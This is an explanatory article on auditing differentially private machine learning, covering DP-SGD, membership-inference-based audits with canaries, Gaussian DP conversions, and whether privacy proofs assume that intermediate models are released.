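# End-to-end (black-box) auditing of differentially private systems, and the assumption that intermediate models are released

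## What does differential privacy promise, and what does an audit measure?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical definition of privacy for systems that compute something from data about people, such as a table of census counts or a trained machine-learning model. Roughly, it requires the system's output to be about equally likely whether or not any one person's record was in the data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the definition in 2006, and Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have since adopted it. Removing names from a dataset is a poor substitute because outsiders can sometimes restore them, as they did with the search logs that AOL released and the film ratings that Netflix published (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019, *Gaussian Differential Privacy*).

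A differential privacy guarantee is proved for an algorithm on paper. In a privacy audit, an auditor attacks the running system and measures how much the attack reveals about a single record. An end-to-end audit leaves the system as it is, and the auditor chooses its inputs and sees only its final output. For machine-learning models, the proof and the end-to-end audit describe different situations, because the usual proof assumes the attacker sees the model after every training step, while most systems release only the final model. How much this difference matters is still disputed, and the disagreement is about what the proven and measured numbers mean.

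### The definition

Let M be a randomised algorithm, which the literature calls a mechanism, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so neither dataset can make any outcome much more likely than the other does. The parameter ε sets how much more likely, through the factor e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and close to 3,000 at ε = 8. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which private image classifiers needed an ε of about 8 to pass 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

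The parameter δ allows for rare outcomes that break the ε bound. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, advise keeping δ below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Otherwise, a mechanism could pick one record at random, publish it in full, and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record.

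The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random choices. The definition assumes nothing about how the data arose or what the attacker already knows, and it covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including unrealistic ones. The guarantee also holds under post-processing, meaning that no further computation on the output can weaken it. Auditors routinely rely on this property, which lets them reduce a model with millions of parameters to one number and still use that number to test the proven guarantee.

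### Which datasets count as neighbours

"Differ in one record" has two common meanings. Under add/remove adjacency, D′ is D with one record inserted or deleted. Under replace adjacency (also called "substitute", "edit" or "bounded"), D′ is D with one record replaced by another, so the datasets have the same size. The monograph *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) calls add/remove the natural choice for a person deciding whether to opt out of training. A third notion, zero-out adjacency, replaces a record with a blank that contributes nothing, which keeps the sizes equal and stays close to add/remove in meaning. A "record" can also be larger than one row. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) audits at the user level, where neighbouring datasets differ in everything one user contributed.

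Replacing a record amounts to one removal and one addition, so the same algorithm has a weaker guarantee under replacement. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, give the general conversion: a mechanism that is (ε, δ)-DP under add/remove is (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-DP under replacement. A proved ε of 4 with δ = 10⁻⁵ thus becomes an ε of 8 with δ of about 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. (For particular algorithms a direct analysis can do better than this generic rule.)

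An audit and the proof it tests must therefore use the same definition of neighboring datasets. If an auditor swaps one record for another and measures a leakage of 6, the result does not necessarily violate a proved ε of 4 under add/remove. Pradhan and colleagues ran audits of this kind on models trained with DP and found that the measured leakage could exceed the ε computed under add/remove but stayed within the ε computed under replacement. Most DP software, including the widely used library Opacus, reports add/remove values. These overstate the protection of someone whose presence in the data is already known and whose label or other attribute the attacker wants to infer. Theory papers also differ in which definition they use. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) points out that the first analysis of private training in the style of Dong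 and colleagues used replacement, while later accounting work uses add/remove.

### How DP-SGD trains a model

Most private training of neural networks uses differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary gradient descent computes a gradient for each training example, which is a vector describing how a small change in each model parameter would change the error on that example. It then moves the parameters in the direction opposite the average gradient, and repeats the process many times. DP-SGD changes this loop to limit how much any single example can affect the parameters. In Abadi and colleagues' version, one step goes as follows.

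1. Sample a batch. Each of the N records enters independently with probability q = L/N, so that a batch holds L records on average.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each record in the batch and clip it to norm C. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction; a shorter one stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
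4. Divide by L and move the parameters θ against the result, scaled by the learning rate η.

In one line,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/L) · [ Σᵢ clip(gᵢ, C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ].

The privacy guarantee needs both clipping and noise. Clipping ensures that adding or removing one record shifts the sum of gradients by at most C. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, so the shift is at most 1/σ standard deviations. Replacing a record can shift the sum by as much as 2C if the old and new gradients point in opposite directions, which explains the factor of two in the previous section. Sampling adds further privacy because most batches don't include a given record.

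An accounting procedure then combines the privacy loss of all the steps into a single upper bound, the proved ε. For batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtain ε ≈ 1.26. The bound holds for the algorithm as analysed, with independent sampling, but they note that real code usually shuffles the data and cuts it into batches.

### Privacy as a guessing game

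The definition has an equivalent form that can be tested. Someone runs the mechanism on either D or D′, which is D plus one record, and gives the output to an attacker, who must say which dataset was used. Dong and colleagues describe this as asking whether Alice is in the data. In machine learning, this is called a membership inference attack.

Two error rates describe any such attacker. The false positive rate α is the share of runs without the record in which the attacker answers "in". The false negative rate β is the share of runs with the record in which the attacker answers "out". Now take S in the definition to be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to answer "in", and then take the set of all the others. The result is a pair of constraints:

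1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ  and  1 − α ≤ e^ε · β + δ.

DP restricts the two error rates jointly, because neither is informative alone. An attacker who always answers "in", for example, never misses the record but has learned nothing. With ε = 1, negligible δ and a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker can detect the record in at most 2.7% of the runs that contain it. With ε = 4, that limit rises to 55%. With ε = 8, the first constraint no longer limits detection at that false positive rate, and the second requires only that the attacker miss the record in about one in 3,000 of the runs that contain it.

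ε also limits how accurately an attacker can guess which of two datasets was used. If δ = 0 and a fair coin decides between the datasets, no attacker can be right more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 73% for ε = 1, 88% for ε = 2 and 98% for ε = 4. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) uses this bound.

A mechanism is (ε, δ)-DP if and only if every attack on every pair of neighbouring datasets obeys both constraints. An audit can therefore refute a claim of (ε, δ)-DP with a single attack that violates either constraint, but it cannot prove the claim by testing only some attacks.

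### The audit loop

An auditor plays this game many times and works backwards from the error rates. She fixes a dataset and a canary, a record planted to test for leakage. She trains many models on the dataset alone and many on the dataset plus the canary, with fresh randomness in each run, then reduces each trained model to a score. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) derives the score from the final model's loss on the canary, which measures how badly the model predicts it. An unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on the canary. The auditor answers "in" for scores on one side of a threshold and "out" for scores on the other, then counts the wrong answers to estimate α and β.

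The last step solves the two constraints for ε. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, write the result as

audited ε = max{ ln((1 − β − δ)/α), ln((1 − α − δ)/β), 0 },

with upper confidence bounds in place of the raw error rates, to allow for the limited number of runs. The mechanism cannot satisfy DP with any smaller ε at that δ, except with the small probability that the confidence bounds have failed.

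Suppose an attack flags 45% of the runs with the canary and 1% of the runs without it. Ignoring δ and sampling error, the first term is ln(0.45/0.01) ≈ 3.8 and the second is ln(0.99/0.55) ≈ 0.6. The audited ε is the larger of the two, 3.8. With equal numbers of both kinds of run, the attack is right 72% of the time, and the accuracy formula alone would give an ε of only 0.9. The audited ε is higher because the attack rarely raises a false alarm. An auditor therefore looks for a threshold at which a positive answer is nearly always correct, even if the attack then misses most of the runs that contain the canary.

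*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited the published code of Backpropagation Clipping, a training method with a claimed ε of 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a classifier of handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. The canary was a single mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. The auditors trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without. Their attack flagged 4.922% of the first group and 0.174% of the second, so it was only slightly more accurate than random guessing. But under the claimed guarantee, an attack with that false positive rate could have flagged at most about 0.22% of the models trained on the canary. After a very cautious allowance for sampling error, the audited ε was 2.79, more than ten times the claim. The code had divided by the batch size once too often when computing how much one record could change a gradient, so it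 added far too little noise.

Tramèr and colleagues chose both the canary and the threshold in preliminary runs, then discarded those models before the real test. This matters because if an auditor tries many thresholds and reports the best one on the same runs, the result is partly due to luck. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) found that many published audits had done this without correcting for it.

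### Gaussian differential privacy

An (ε, δ) pair bounds the two error rates with straight lines, while the noise in DP-SGD is Gaussian and produces a curve. Dong and colleagues proposed a definition that follows the curve. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, if telling any two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a number came from the normal distribution N(0, 1) or from N(μ, 1). In terms of error rates,

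β ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At μ = 0 the two bell curves coincide and the attacker can only guess. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7%, which they regard as basically no privacy. The link to DP-SGD is direct: one step on the full dataset shifts the sum by at most C under noise of spread σC, and so is 1/σ-GDP under add/remove.

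The definition converts exactly into the older one. A mechanism is μ-GDP if and only if it is (ε, δ(ε))-DP for every ε ≥ 0, with

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At δ = 10⁻⁵, for instance, μ = 1 corresponds to an ε of about 4.4. An auditor can therefore solve the Gaussian constraint for μ,

audited μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

again with upper confidence bounds for α and β, and convert to ε at the end. Dorseuil and colleagues prefer this route because it gives tighter results than the direct formula.

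The Gaussian conversion can give a much larger ε than the direct formula. The attack from the worked example, with α = 1% and β = 55%, gives μ ≈ 2.2, which converts to an ε of about 11.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The direct formula gave 3.8 from the same error rates because it uses only the ratio observed at a false positive rate of 1%. The conversion assumes that the scores behave like two shifted Gaussians, in which case that ratio keeps growing as the threshold moves further into the tail. The larger ε therefore depends on tail events that no run has shown. Nasr and colleagues defend this step as using knowledge about the mechanism, since someone who knows that data are Gaussian can infer the tails from the middle.

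Unlike the direct formula, the Gaussian conversion assumes that the mechanism has a Gaussian shape, and that assumption has to be correct. Some mechanisms with ε = 3.81 and δ = 0 yield exactly these error rates, and for them a figure of 11.3 would be false. Modi and colleagues therefore class the conversion as a heuristic that can inflate the audited ε, although they use it in their main results to stay comparable with earlier audits. The heuristic is reasonable for DP-SGD, where the Gaussian shape is often a good approximation. Two audited values are comparable only if both were computed the same way.

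### What an audit can and cannot show

Modi and colleagues put the relation between the numbers in one formula. Every mechanism has a true ε at a given δ: the logarithm of the largest ratio (Pr[M(D) ∈ S] − δ)/Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] over all neighbouring pairs and all sets of outputs. A proof bounds this quantity from above. An audit picks one pair and one set, or a few, and so bounds it from below. If the proof is right, the code matches it and the statistics are sound, then

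audited ε ≤ true ε ≤ proved ε.

If an audited ε is above the proved one, something in this chain is wrong, usually the code. An audited ε below the proved one shows that the system leaks at least that much to at least one attacker.

No audit can show that a system is private. An audit's confidence level covers only chance error in the measured rates of one attack on one pair of datasets, not attacks that nobody tried. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) therefore go too far in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* when they write that if an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, users can be assured at some level of confidence that the implementation satisfies it. They concede much of this limitation when they warn that a loose audit could pass a system that leaks twice what its proof allows.

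Jagielski and colleagues give a clear example of how a weak attack can make a system look private. They ran a standard data-poisoning attack against a model trained with gradient clipping but no noise, which has no DP guarantee and therefore an infinite proved ε. The audited ε was at most 0.11. Read as a measurement of privacy, that figure would make an unprotected system look highly private. An attack designed to account for clipping found far more leakage. They call it "hopeless to try to anticipate all future attacks" and compare auditing to cryptanalysis, where failed attacks build some confidence in a cipher without proving it secure.

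A gap between the proved ε and the audited ε can therefore have several causes. If a model has a proved ε of 8 and the best audit reaches 2, the attack may be weak or the proof may be loose. The attack and the proof may also both be as good as possible but concern different attackers. The proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees every step of training, while the auditor may have seen only the final model.

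## Why does the standard analysis of DP-SGD assume that every intermediate model is released?

Differential privacy is a property of an algorithm's output, so a proof must specify what the output is. DP-SGD produces a sequence of models θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_T, and most developers release only θ_T. The standard proof treats the whole sequence as the output because it analyzes training one step at a time. As Modi and colleagues point out, its bound therefore holds even for an attack that uses every model in the sequence.

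### From one step to the whole run

Abadi and colleagues considered the more direct approach of training normally and then adding noise to the final parameters. The right amount of noise depends on how far one record can move those parameters, and for a neural network there is generally no useful bound on that distance. Noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. They therefore used clipping to bound each record's influence inside the training loop.

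A single step is easy to analyse if the attacker already knows its starting model θₜ. Suppose that D′ is D plus one record and, for now, that batches are not randomly sampled. A gradient depends only on the record and θₜ, so the records that D and D′ share have the same gradients in both cases. The two clipped sums therefore differ only by the extra record's clipped gradient, which makes the step 1/σ-GDP, as before. This holds for any θₜ, including one that earlier steps produced from the same private data.

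A composition theorem then combines the steps. In the version that Dong and colleagues prove, each mechanism in a sequence may use the outputs of all earlier ones, provided that it meets its own guarantee whatever those outputs were. The combined mechanism releases the full list of outputs. If the steps are μ₁-GDP, μ₂-GDP and so on, the list is μ-GDP with

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_T²),

which equals √T/σ when all T steps use the same noise.

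The final model is the last entry in this list. Discarding the other entries is post-processing, which cannot increase leakage, so the bound also covers an attacker who sees only the final model. The word "assumption" is therefore slightly misleading, because the proof is correct whether or not anyone publishes the intermediate models. If nobody does, the bound may be larger than necessary.

The single-step argument fails when θₜ is hidden, because the extra record has changed the distribution of θₜ by step t. The shared records then also have different gradients under the two datasets, and those differences affect the next step. A proof for the final model alone would have to account for these differences through the rest of training, and in a neural network nothing guarantees that they shrink.

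### A worked example

Take σ = 10 and T = 100, with every record in every batch. Each step is 0.1-GDP, and the whole run is √100/10 = 1-GDP. At δ = 0.00001 this is the ε of about 4.4 from the previous section:

δ(4.38) = Φ(−3.88) − e^4.38 · Φ(−4.88) ≈ 0.000052 − 0.000042 ≈ 0.00001.

The same number follows from what an attacker can compute. Suppose she knows every record, including the canary, but not whether the canary was used in training. At each step she computes the clipped sum of the other records' gradients at θₜ. She then recovers the noisy sum from the change between θₜ and θₜ₊₁ and subtracts the clipped sum from it, which leaves either pure noise or noise plus the canary's clipped gradient. If that gradient has the full length C, projecting the remainder onto its direction gives her one draw from N(0, 1) if the canary is absent or N(0.1, 1) if it is present, in units of the noise's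 standard deviation.

One draw tells her very little. At a false positive rate of 1%, she would detect the canary in 1.3% of the runs that contain it. But she has 100 draws, and their sum has a standard deviation of 10 and a mean of either 0 or 10. The two cases are now a full standard deviation apart, and she detects the canary 9% of the time. The signal grows in proportion to the number of steps and the noise only with its square root, hence the √T in the formula. (Whether the figure falls when she sees only the hundredth model depends on the loss function, which a later section takes up.)

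Each step satisfies DP with ε ≈ 0.45 at δ = 10⁻⁷, so simply adding up the ε values over 100 steps would give a bound of about 45 at δ = 10⁻⁵, ten times the correct figure. Even under the correct rule, longer training weakens the privacy guarantee. With 400 steps and the same noise, μ rises to 2 and ε to about 10.

Practical DP-SGD samples its batches, so the output of a step is no longer exactly Gaussian. Abadi and colleagues handled this with the moments accountant, which tracks the distribution of the privacy loss in more detail than a single (ε, δ) pair can. This method gave the ε of 1.26 quoted earlier, while the best previous composition theorem gave 9.34 for the same training run. With four times as many steps, the values were 2.55 and 24.22. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) notes that the proved ε of a model could fall years after its training, as theorists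 found better ways to analyse the same algorithm. These gains came from adding up the privacy losses more exactly, and the proofs still assumed that the attacker sees every step.

### Systems that reveal the steps, and systems that do not

Some systems do expose the intermediate results. In federated learning, participants train a shared model by exchanging updates, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* models an eavesdropper who sees only the noisy averaged gradient of every round. A developer who publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, also reveals some of the intermediate models. For such systems, the standard proof describes a realistic attacker, and a bound for the final model alone would not apply.

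Modi and colleagues observe that a company training on its own servers can rule this attacker out by computing its own gradients and keeping its checkpoints private. The standard analysis still makes the assumption in this case because there is no better proof. In 2021 Nasr and colleagues wrote that composition was the only known way to analyse DP-SGD for deep networks, and that theorists would drop the intermediate models from the analysis if they knew how. Annamalai and colleagues use the same example to distinguish assumptions that worst-case protection requires from those that reflect the limits of current proof techniques.

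Better proofs exist for simpler models. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) showed that hiding the intermediate results strongly improves the guarantee when each step is contractive, meaning it never moves two models further apart. Gradient steps on suitable convex losses have this property. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) extended the technique to the random batches of stochastic gradient descent. Neural networks do not have convex losses, however, and *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) still called the composition analysis the state of the art in practice. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) likewise describes the guarantee as per-round guarantees joined by composition.

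### An audit with an adversarial dataset

Even without a better proof, an auditor can test whether the existing bound is tight. If an attack reaches the proved ε using only the powers the proof gives the attacker, better accounting cannot lower the bound. To lower it, theorists would have to change the algorithm or assume a weaker attacker.

The proof allows the attacker to do much more than see the intermediate models. It starts from clipped gradients and doesn't depend on how they were produced, so the attacker may insert a gradient that no real record would produce, and may use a different one at every step. The attacker may also choose all the other records and set the learning rate. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues built six attackers, ranging from one with almost none of these powers to one with all of them, and ran most of the attacks 1,000 times.

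The weakest attacker planted an ordinary record, queried the finished model and saw the confidence scores for its answers. For CIFAR-10 classifiers with a proven ε of 4, the attack flagged 1.7% of the models trained with the record and 0.2% of those trained without it. The audited ε was 0.31.

The strongest attacker worked as follows.

1. She labels a set of random inputs with the untrained network's own predictions. The network then fits these data perfectly, and their gradients are zero.
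2. She sets the learning rate to zero. Otherwise the added noise would move the parameters, and the other records would no longer have zero gradients.
3. She plants a gradient canary of length C, which pushes some chosen parameters up and others down by equal amounts.
4. She looks for this pattern in the noisy gradient of each step and combines the evidence from all steps into a single guess.

With this attack, the audited ε reached 3.6 when the proved ε was 4. With 1,000 trials, even an attacker who guessed right every time could have demonstrated an ε of only 5.6, so the experiment could not have confirmed a much larger proved value.

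The parameters never move in this experiment, so no useful training takes place. Because the other gradients are zero, the attacker faces almost the same game as in the worked example, with random batches added. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a tight result already followed from theory in this case. The attack confirms that the accounting leaves little room for improvement in the full-release setting, and it shows that the audit method can detect leakage when it exists. It provides little evidence about models that people would actually train.

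The results were much weaker on ordinary datasets. An attacker with gradient canaries and access to every step reached an audited ε of only 0.3 when the proved ε was 1, and the gap widened as the proved ε grew. One possible explanation was that the gradients of real records act as extra noise that hides the canary, in which case the proof would be tight only for datasets that nobody uses in practice.

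### Natural data and two training runs

Nasr and colleagues tested this explanation in 2023 and rejected it. Their audit scores each step of training separately, instead of making one guess per trained model. At each step the auditor draws two batches of ordinary data, adds a canary gradient to one, then clips the gradients and adds noise to both sums as DP-SGD would. A batch's score is the dot product of its noisy gradient sum with the canary, which measures how strongly the canary's direction appears in the sum.

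The canary that worked best is zero in every coordinate except one, where it equals the clipping norm C. Ordinary gradients are spread over so many coordinates that they have almost no weight in any one, so real data barely affect the score. After rescaling, the scores follow N(0, σ²) without the canary and N(1, σ²) with it.

A run of 2,500 steps thus yields thousands of scores, where the older method got one guess from each trained model. The audit takes about as much compute as two training runs. The auditor estimates the privacy loss of a single step from the error rates and composes it over all steps to get a total ε.

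The main test used a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, which reached 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The table gives the audited ε for this network at four proved values of ε. The first two columns of results both use the expected shape of DP-SGD's error curve but differ in how they handle statistical uncertainty. The last column applies the direct (ε, δ) formula to the error rates.

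| Proved ε | Error curve, 95% confidence bound | Error curve, 95% Bayesian interval | Direct formula, 95% confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 3.73 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 5.80 | 7.09 | 3.63 |
| 16 | 11.14 | 13.95 | 5.25 |

The choice of data made little difference. At a proved ε of 8, the Bayesian figure was 6.94 for shopping records and 7.12 for randomly labelled images of random pixels. The statistical method mattered more. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the Bayesian intervals give a strictly valid lower bound, so 5.80 is the safer figure for the main test and 7.09 the more optimistic one.

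The totals also depend on a calculation, since nobody attacked the 2,500 steps as a whole. In most of these experiments the canary entered every batch, so the audit measured the noise in a step, and an accounting program calculated the effects of sampling and repetition. The audited ε is, in effect, the proved ε recomputed with the measured noise. The calculation is legitimate in the full-release setting, where composition is exact and a real attacker could add up the scores.

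The method works very well for finding bugs in the noise. Nasr and colleagues deliberately added too little noise to an implementation with a claimed ε of 1.27, and their audit detected the error once the true ε was 1.57. Older methods missed it even at 2.17. They concede that the audit would probably not catch a bug in how the code samples its batches, because it never tests that part of the program.

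### The same auditors with only the final model

Nasr and colleagues also audited the final model alone in 2023, again at a proved ε of 8. They trained 1,000 models with a canary (a blank or mislabelled image) and 1,000 without, and scored each finished model by its confidence in the canary's label. The Bayesian method that had given 7.09 in the full-release setting gave an audited ε of about 1.6 for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The audited ε was much lower for a smaller network and for the shopping data, and the audit found no leakage for random images.

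The drop from 7.09 to 1.6 may not be due only to hiding the intermediate models, because several other things changed too. The canary was an image instead of a gradient, the auditor had one score per model instead of thousands per run, and random sampling now affected the attack directly. Another experiment removed the first difference by letting the auditors see every step but plant only images. The audit of the Wide ResNet stayed nearly tight for a proved ε below 10. However, the auditors designed those images against the current parameters at each step, and they had no straightforward way to do the same for an attacker who must choose the canary before training starts.

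The final-model attack could clearly detect a canary when training added no noise. When Nasr and colleagues only clipped the gradients, the same kind of test gave an audited ε between 23 and 41, depending on the clipping norm, out of a possible 44. With noise, either the final model retained little trace of the canary or the attack failed to find the trace that remained.

Attacks using step-by-step scores in 2023 gained far more from access to the intermediate models than the 2021 experiments did. In 2021, giving the attacker all of these models, with the same poisoned record as canary, raised the audited ε only slightly, and Nasr and colleagues concluded that the final model leaks almost as much as the full sequence. That conclusion was premature, because their attack used the extra models only to take the average or maximum of the canary's loss over time. Even with the extra models, the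 audited ε stayed far below the bound, reaching 0.25 on the shopping data at a proved ε of 2.

Stronger attacks had closed most of the gap between the proven bound on privacy loss and the loss measured by attacks when the attacker sees every step. The 2023 audit did not settle whether the gap for an attacker who sees only the final model came from a loose proof or a weak attack.

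## What makes an audit end-to-end, and why do auditors want one?

For their step-by-step audit in 2023, Nasr and colleagues had to build extra batches and gradient canaries into the training program. To audit the final model, they ran ordinary DP-SGD and only added an image to the training set.

In their 2025 survey, Annamalai and colleagues define an end-to-end audit as one that leaves the mechanism unmodified and only observes its outputs on particular inputs. Only the final-model audit meets this definition. They prefer "end-to-end" to "black-box", which has different meanings in different areas.

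The survey sets two further aims for audits, efficiency and tightness. An efficient audit runs the mechanism only a few times, typically once or twice. Under the formal definition, a tight audit never underestimates the true privacy parameters. But nobody can observe the true ε of a neural network's training run, so in practice auditors call an audit tight when the audited ε is close to the proved ε. If hiding the intermediate models reduces leakage, a perfect end-to-end audit would meet the formal definition but not the practical one, because its ε would be well below the proved ε.

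Annamalai and colleagues reviewed 45 papers and found that audits had met all three aims only for simple mechanisms, such as adding Gaussian noise to a single statistic. These mechanisms have no hidden steps, so an auditor loses nothing by leaving them unmodified. For DP-SGD, auditors have had to give up at least one aim. The step-by-step audit was nearly tight and needed only about two training runs, but it changed the program. Tramèr and colleagues audited Backpropagation Clipping without changing the program, but used 200,000 training runs.

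### What the auditor sees and what she plants

The survey classifies attacks on DP-SGD by which models the attacker sees and what kind of canary she plants. A sample canary is an ordinary training example that she adds to the dataset. With a gradient canary, she replaces the gradient the program would have computed for that example. With a dataset canary, she writes the entire dataset. The table shows whether published audits are tight for each combination, according to the survey.

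| | Sample canary | Gradient canary | Dataset canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intermediate models visible | Not tight | Tight | Tight |
| Only the final model visible | Not tight (end-to-end) | Not tight | Tight |

The verdict on sample canaries with all models visible is open to dispute, because the survey's grid omits a nearly tight audit that belongs there, which Nasr and colleagues ran on a Wide ResNet with image canaries. However, they used only the first 250 of 2,500 steps, because canary images leaked less later in training. A smaller network also gave much looser results.

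Opinions also differ on the end-to-end cell. The survey names one tight audit there, by Feng and colleagues, which covers only logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network. Modi and colleagues call an audit nearly tight if, for example, the audited ε is within 30% of the proved one, and they include the final-model audit by Annamalai and De Cristofaro. The survey marks that audit as not tight, although Annamalai and De Cristofaro also co-wrote the survey.

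Most of the settings in the grid are not end-to-end because they require changes to the program. An auditor who wants the intermediate models needs the program to save and release what it would normally discard, and one who wants to insert a gradient canary has to modify the training loop. Excluding dataset canaries is harder to justify. An auditor could construct an adversarial dataset, run the unmodified program on it and look only at the final model, which would satisfy the survey's definition. Annamalai and colleagues nevertheless count only sample canaries, arguing that adversarial datasets can ruin the model and may not reflect real threats. They therefore apply the label only when the program is unmodified and they consider the attack realistic.

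### One setting, several names

Papers on DP-SGD rarely use the grid's terms, and their own labels overlap. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used "white-box" for any attacker who sees every training step, whether the canaries were gradients or images. They used "black-box" for one who plants an example before training and sees only the final model. They had no name for an attacker who uses gradient canaries but sees only the final model.

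Pradhan and colleagues call that attacker "hidden-state" and reserve "black-box" for sample canaries. Yet they also use "hidden-state" for their experiments with crafted and mislabelled images, where the attacker plants an ordinary input and reads the final model's outputs. They label their dataset-canary attack "visible-state", their other name for white-box, even though they assume that the attacker cannot access intermediate updates. Modi and colleagues use "hidden state" for any attack on the final model alone and add "input space" or "gradient space" to specify the canary. An end-to-end audit is therefore called "black-box" in one paper and "hidden state, input space" in another.

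Nasr and colleagues use "end-to-end" differently, to mean the whole training run rather than a single step. They compute their "end-to-end" ε by measuring individual steps and composing the results, so their audit is not end-to-end in the survey's sense.

### When the auditor chooses the starting point

The privacy proof for DP-SGD holds for any initial parameters θ₀. Annamalai and De Cristofaro therefore choose initial parameters that make the canary easier to detect. They use an ordinary sample as the canary and examine only the final model. The survey classifies this audit as end-to-end.

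Whether an end-to-end audit should let the auditor fix the initial parameters θ₀ depends on where they come from in the deployed system. If the developer fine-tunes a public model, θ₀ comes from outside the program, and it is reasonable to treat it as another input. If the developer trains from scratch, the program usually draws θ₀ at random, so an auditor who fixes it replaces part of the program. This can change the result. According to Modi and colleagues, Jagielski and colleagues observed that random initialisation lowers the audited ε. Fixing θ₀ is still a legitimate way to test the privacy proof, which doesn't rely on random initialisation, but the audited ε can be higher than the same attack would achieve against the deployed system.

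### A realistic attacker and a portable method

An end-to-end audit gives the attacker about as much access as an outsider would have to a published model. Nasr and colleagues call this perhaps the most realistic of their settings. Theory is least helpful here, but an audit can at least estimate the privacy leakage to the attacker the developer expects.

An end-to-end audit gives the attacker a realistic view of the system but, as a precaution, still assumes she is much stronger than most real attackers. In the standard set-up, she knows every record except the canary and can train many models of her own to calibrate her threshold. She also picks an example that is likely to leak, such as a mislabelled image.

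End-to-end audits can also be reused across training algorithms. Annamalai and colleagues mention PATE, which trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their votes with noise, and DP-ZO, which estimates the direction of each update without computing gradients. A step-by-step audit designed for DP-SGD would have to be rebuilt for either. An auditor who plants a record and measures the final model's loss on it can use the same script for all three.

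The same script may not be equally strong for every algorithm, though. An auditor who wants a method that works for any algorithm has to use the direct formula instead of the Gaussian conversion, and it usually gives lower values. Attacks have also been developed mostly for DP-SGD, which Modi and colleagues note is the subject of almost all existing audits. When they added a filter to DP-SGD that discards suspicious training examples, the proved ε stayed the same, but a range of existing audits found an ε of roughly zero. They leave open whether the filtered algorithm leaks less or current audits fail to detect its leakage.

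### Testing the code that runs

Programmers often make mistakes when they turn a proved algorithm into code. The survey cites manual reviews of the Sparse Vector Technique, a basic DP method for answering a long series of yes-or-no questions. Most of the implementations reviewed were not differentially private. Programs that check source code automatically can help, but they require special programming languages and assume that basic operations, such as generating Gaussian noise, are correct. An end-to-end audit doesn't need that assumption, because it runs the same sampling, clipping and noise code as the real system.

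Three known faults in DP training code show how much this is worth.

Backpropagation Clipping limits the inputs to each layer and the error signal that flows back through it, instead of clipping finished gradients. The loss function in the code averaged over a batch of 4,096 records, so each record's error signal had already shrunk by a factor of 4,096 when the program clipped it. One record could still change the batch gradient by the full clipping limit, but the code set the noise for a maximum change 4,096 times smaller.

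Tramèr and colleagues found this fault with an end-to-end audit, then read the code to find the cause. They used 200,000 training runs for emphasis, but estimated that 1,000 models, trained in about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence. They knew of two earlier DP implementations with very similar mistakes.

An audit with gradient canaries could easily have missed the fault. If the auditor had inserted a gradient of the claimed maximum length for one record, the audit would have found nothing wrong, because the noise was correct for a gradient of that length. The fault was that real records could produce gradients 4,096 times longer, and the inserted canary would have bypassed the code that let them through. A check needing less computation would also have worked. The length of a batch gradient should never exceed the batch size times the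 claimed maximum for one record, and Tramèr and colleagues found that the program violated this limit.

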